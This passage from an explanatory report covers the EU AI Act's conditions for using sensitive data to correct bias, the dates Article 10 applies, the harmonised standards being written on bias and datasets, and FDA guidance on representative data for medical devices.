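- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of a tool for assessing permit applications, which can shut some groups out of public services even if it isn't classed as high-risk. Article 4a doesn't oblige the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

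The proposed test for them was that the use be "necessary and proportionate", according to the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a set of answers to national governments in January. The final text applies a "strictly necessary" test to everyone.

Some of these conditions are poorly suited to testing. A provider who deletes ethnicity data after correcting one version of a model can't use that data to check the next version. The ban on access by other parties also seems to stop a provider from giving the data to an outside auditor. The first condition shouldn't be hard to meet for testing, though, because artificial records can't show how often a model is wrong about real people.

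### When the rules apply, and who will define "representative"

Article 4a is already in force, but Article 10 is not yet binding. The European Union postponed Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

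The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. These matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks each standard against the Act, then lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European standards bodies are writing them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called an exceptional step to speed up the work. If the consultation on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

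The Commission announced the first listing of a harmonised standard on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The two standards most relevant to representative data, prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on datasets, were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

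The dataset standard could settle much of what Article 10 leaves open. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* includes metrics for representativeness in the standard's scope. If the metric is closeness to the population's proportions, a dataset with equal numbers of examples from a 10% group and a 90% group will score badly. If the metric is a minimum number of examples per group, that dataset will do well, and a proportional one may fail because it has too few examples from the smaller group. The committee's choice of metric would greatly affect what data providers collect.

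Article 4a is hard to turn into a standard too. Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for the dataset standard, asked in 2025 how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary" (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*).

Outsiders can't easily follow these choices. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

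### American guidance on medical devices

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, training and test data should sufficiently represent the intended patients by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, in samples of adequate size, and the test data should be independent of the training data. In a draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report a device's performance for subgroups of patients.

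This is closer to what a patient from a small group needs, because it calls for results as well as suitable data. But the American documents are recommendations, and "adequate size" is as vague as "sufficiently representative".

The EU's AI rules for medical devices may also change before they apply. In January 2026, the European Commission told governments it had proposed leaving AI requirements for these devices to medical device law. The July amendments made that change only for machinery, so Article 10 is still due to cover high-risk medical devices from August 2028.
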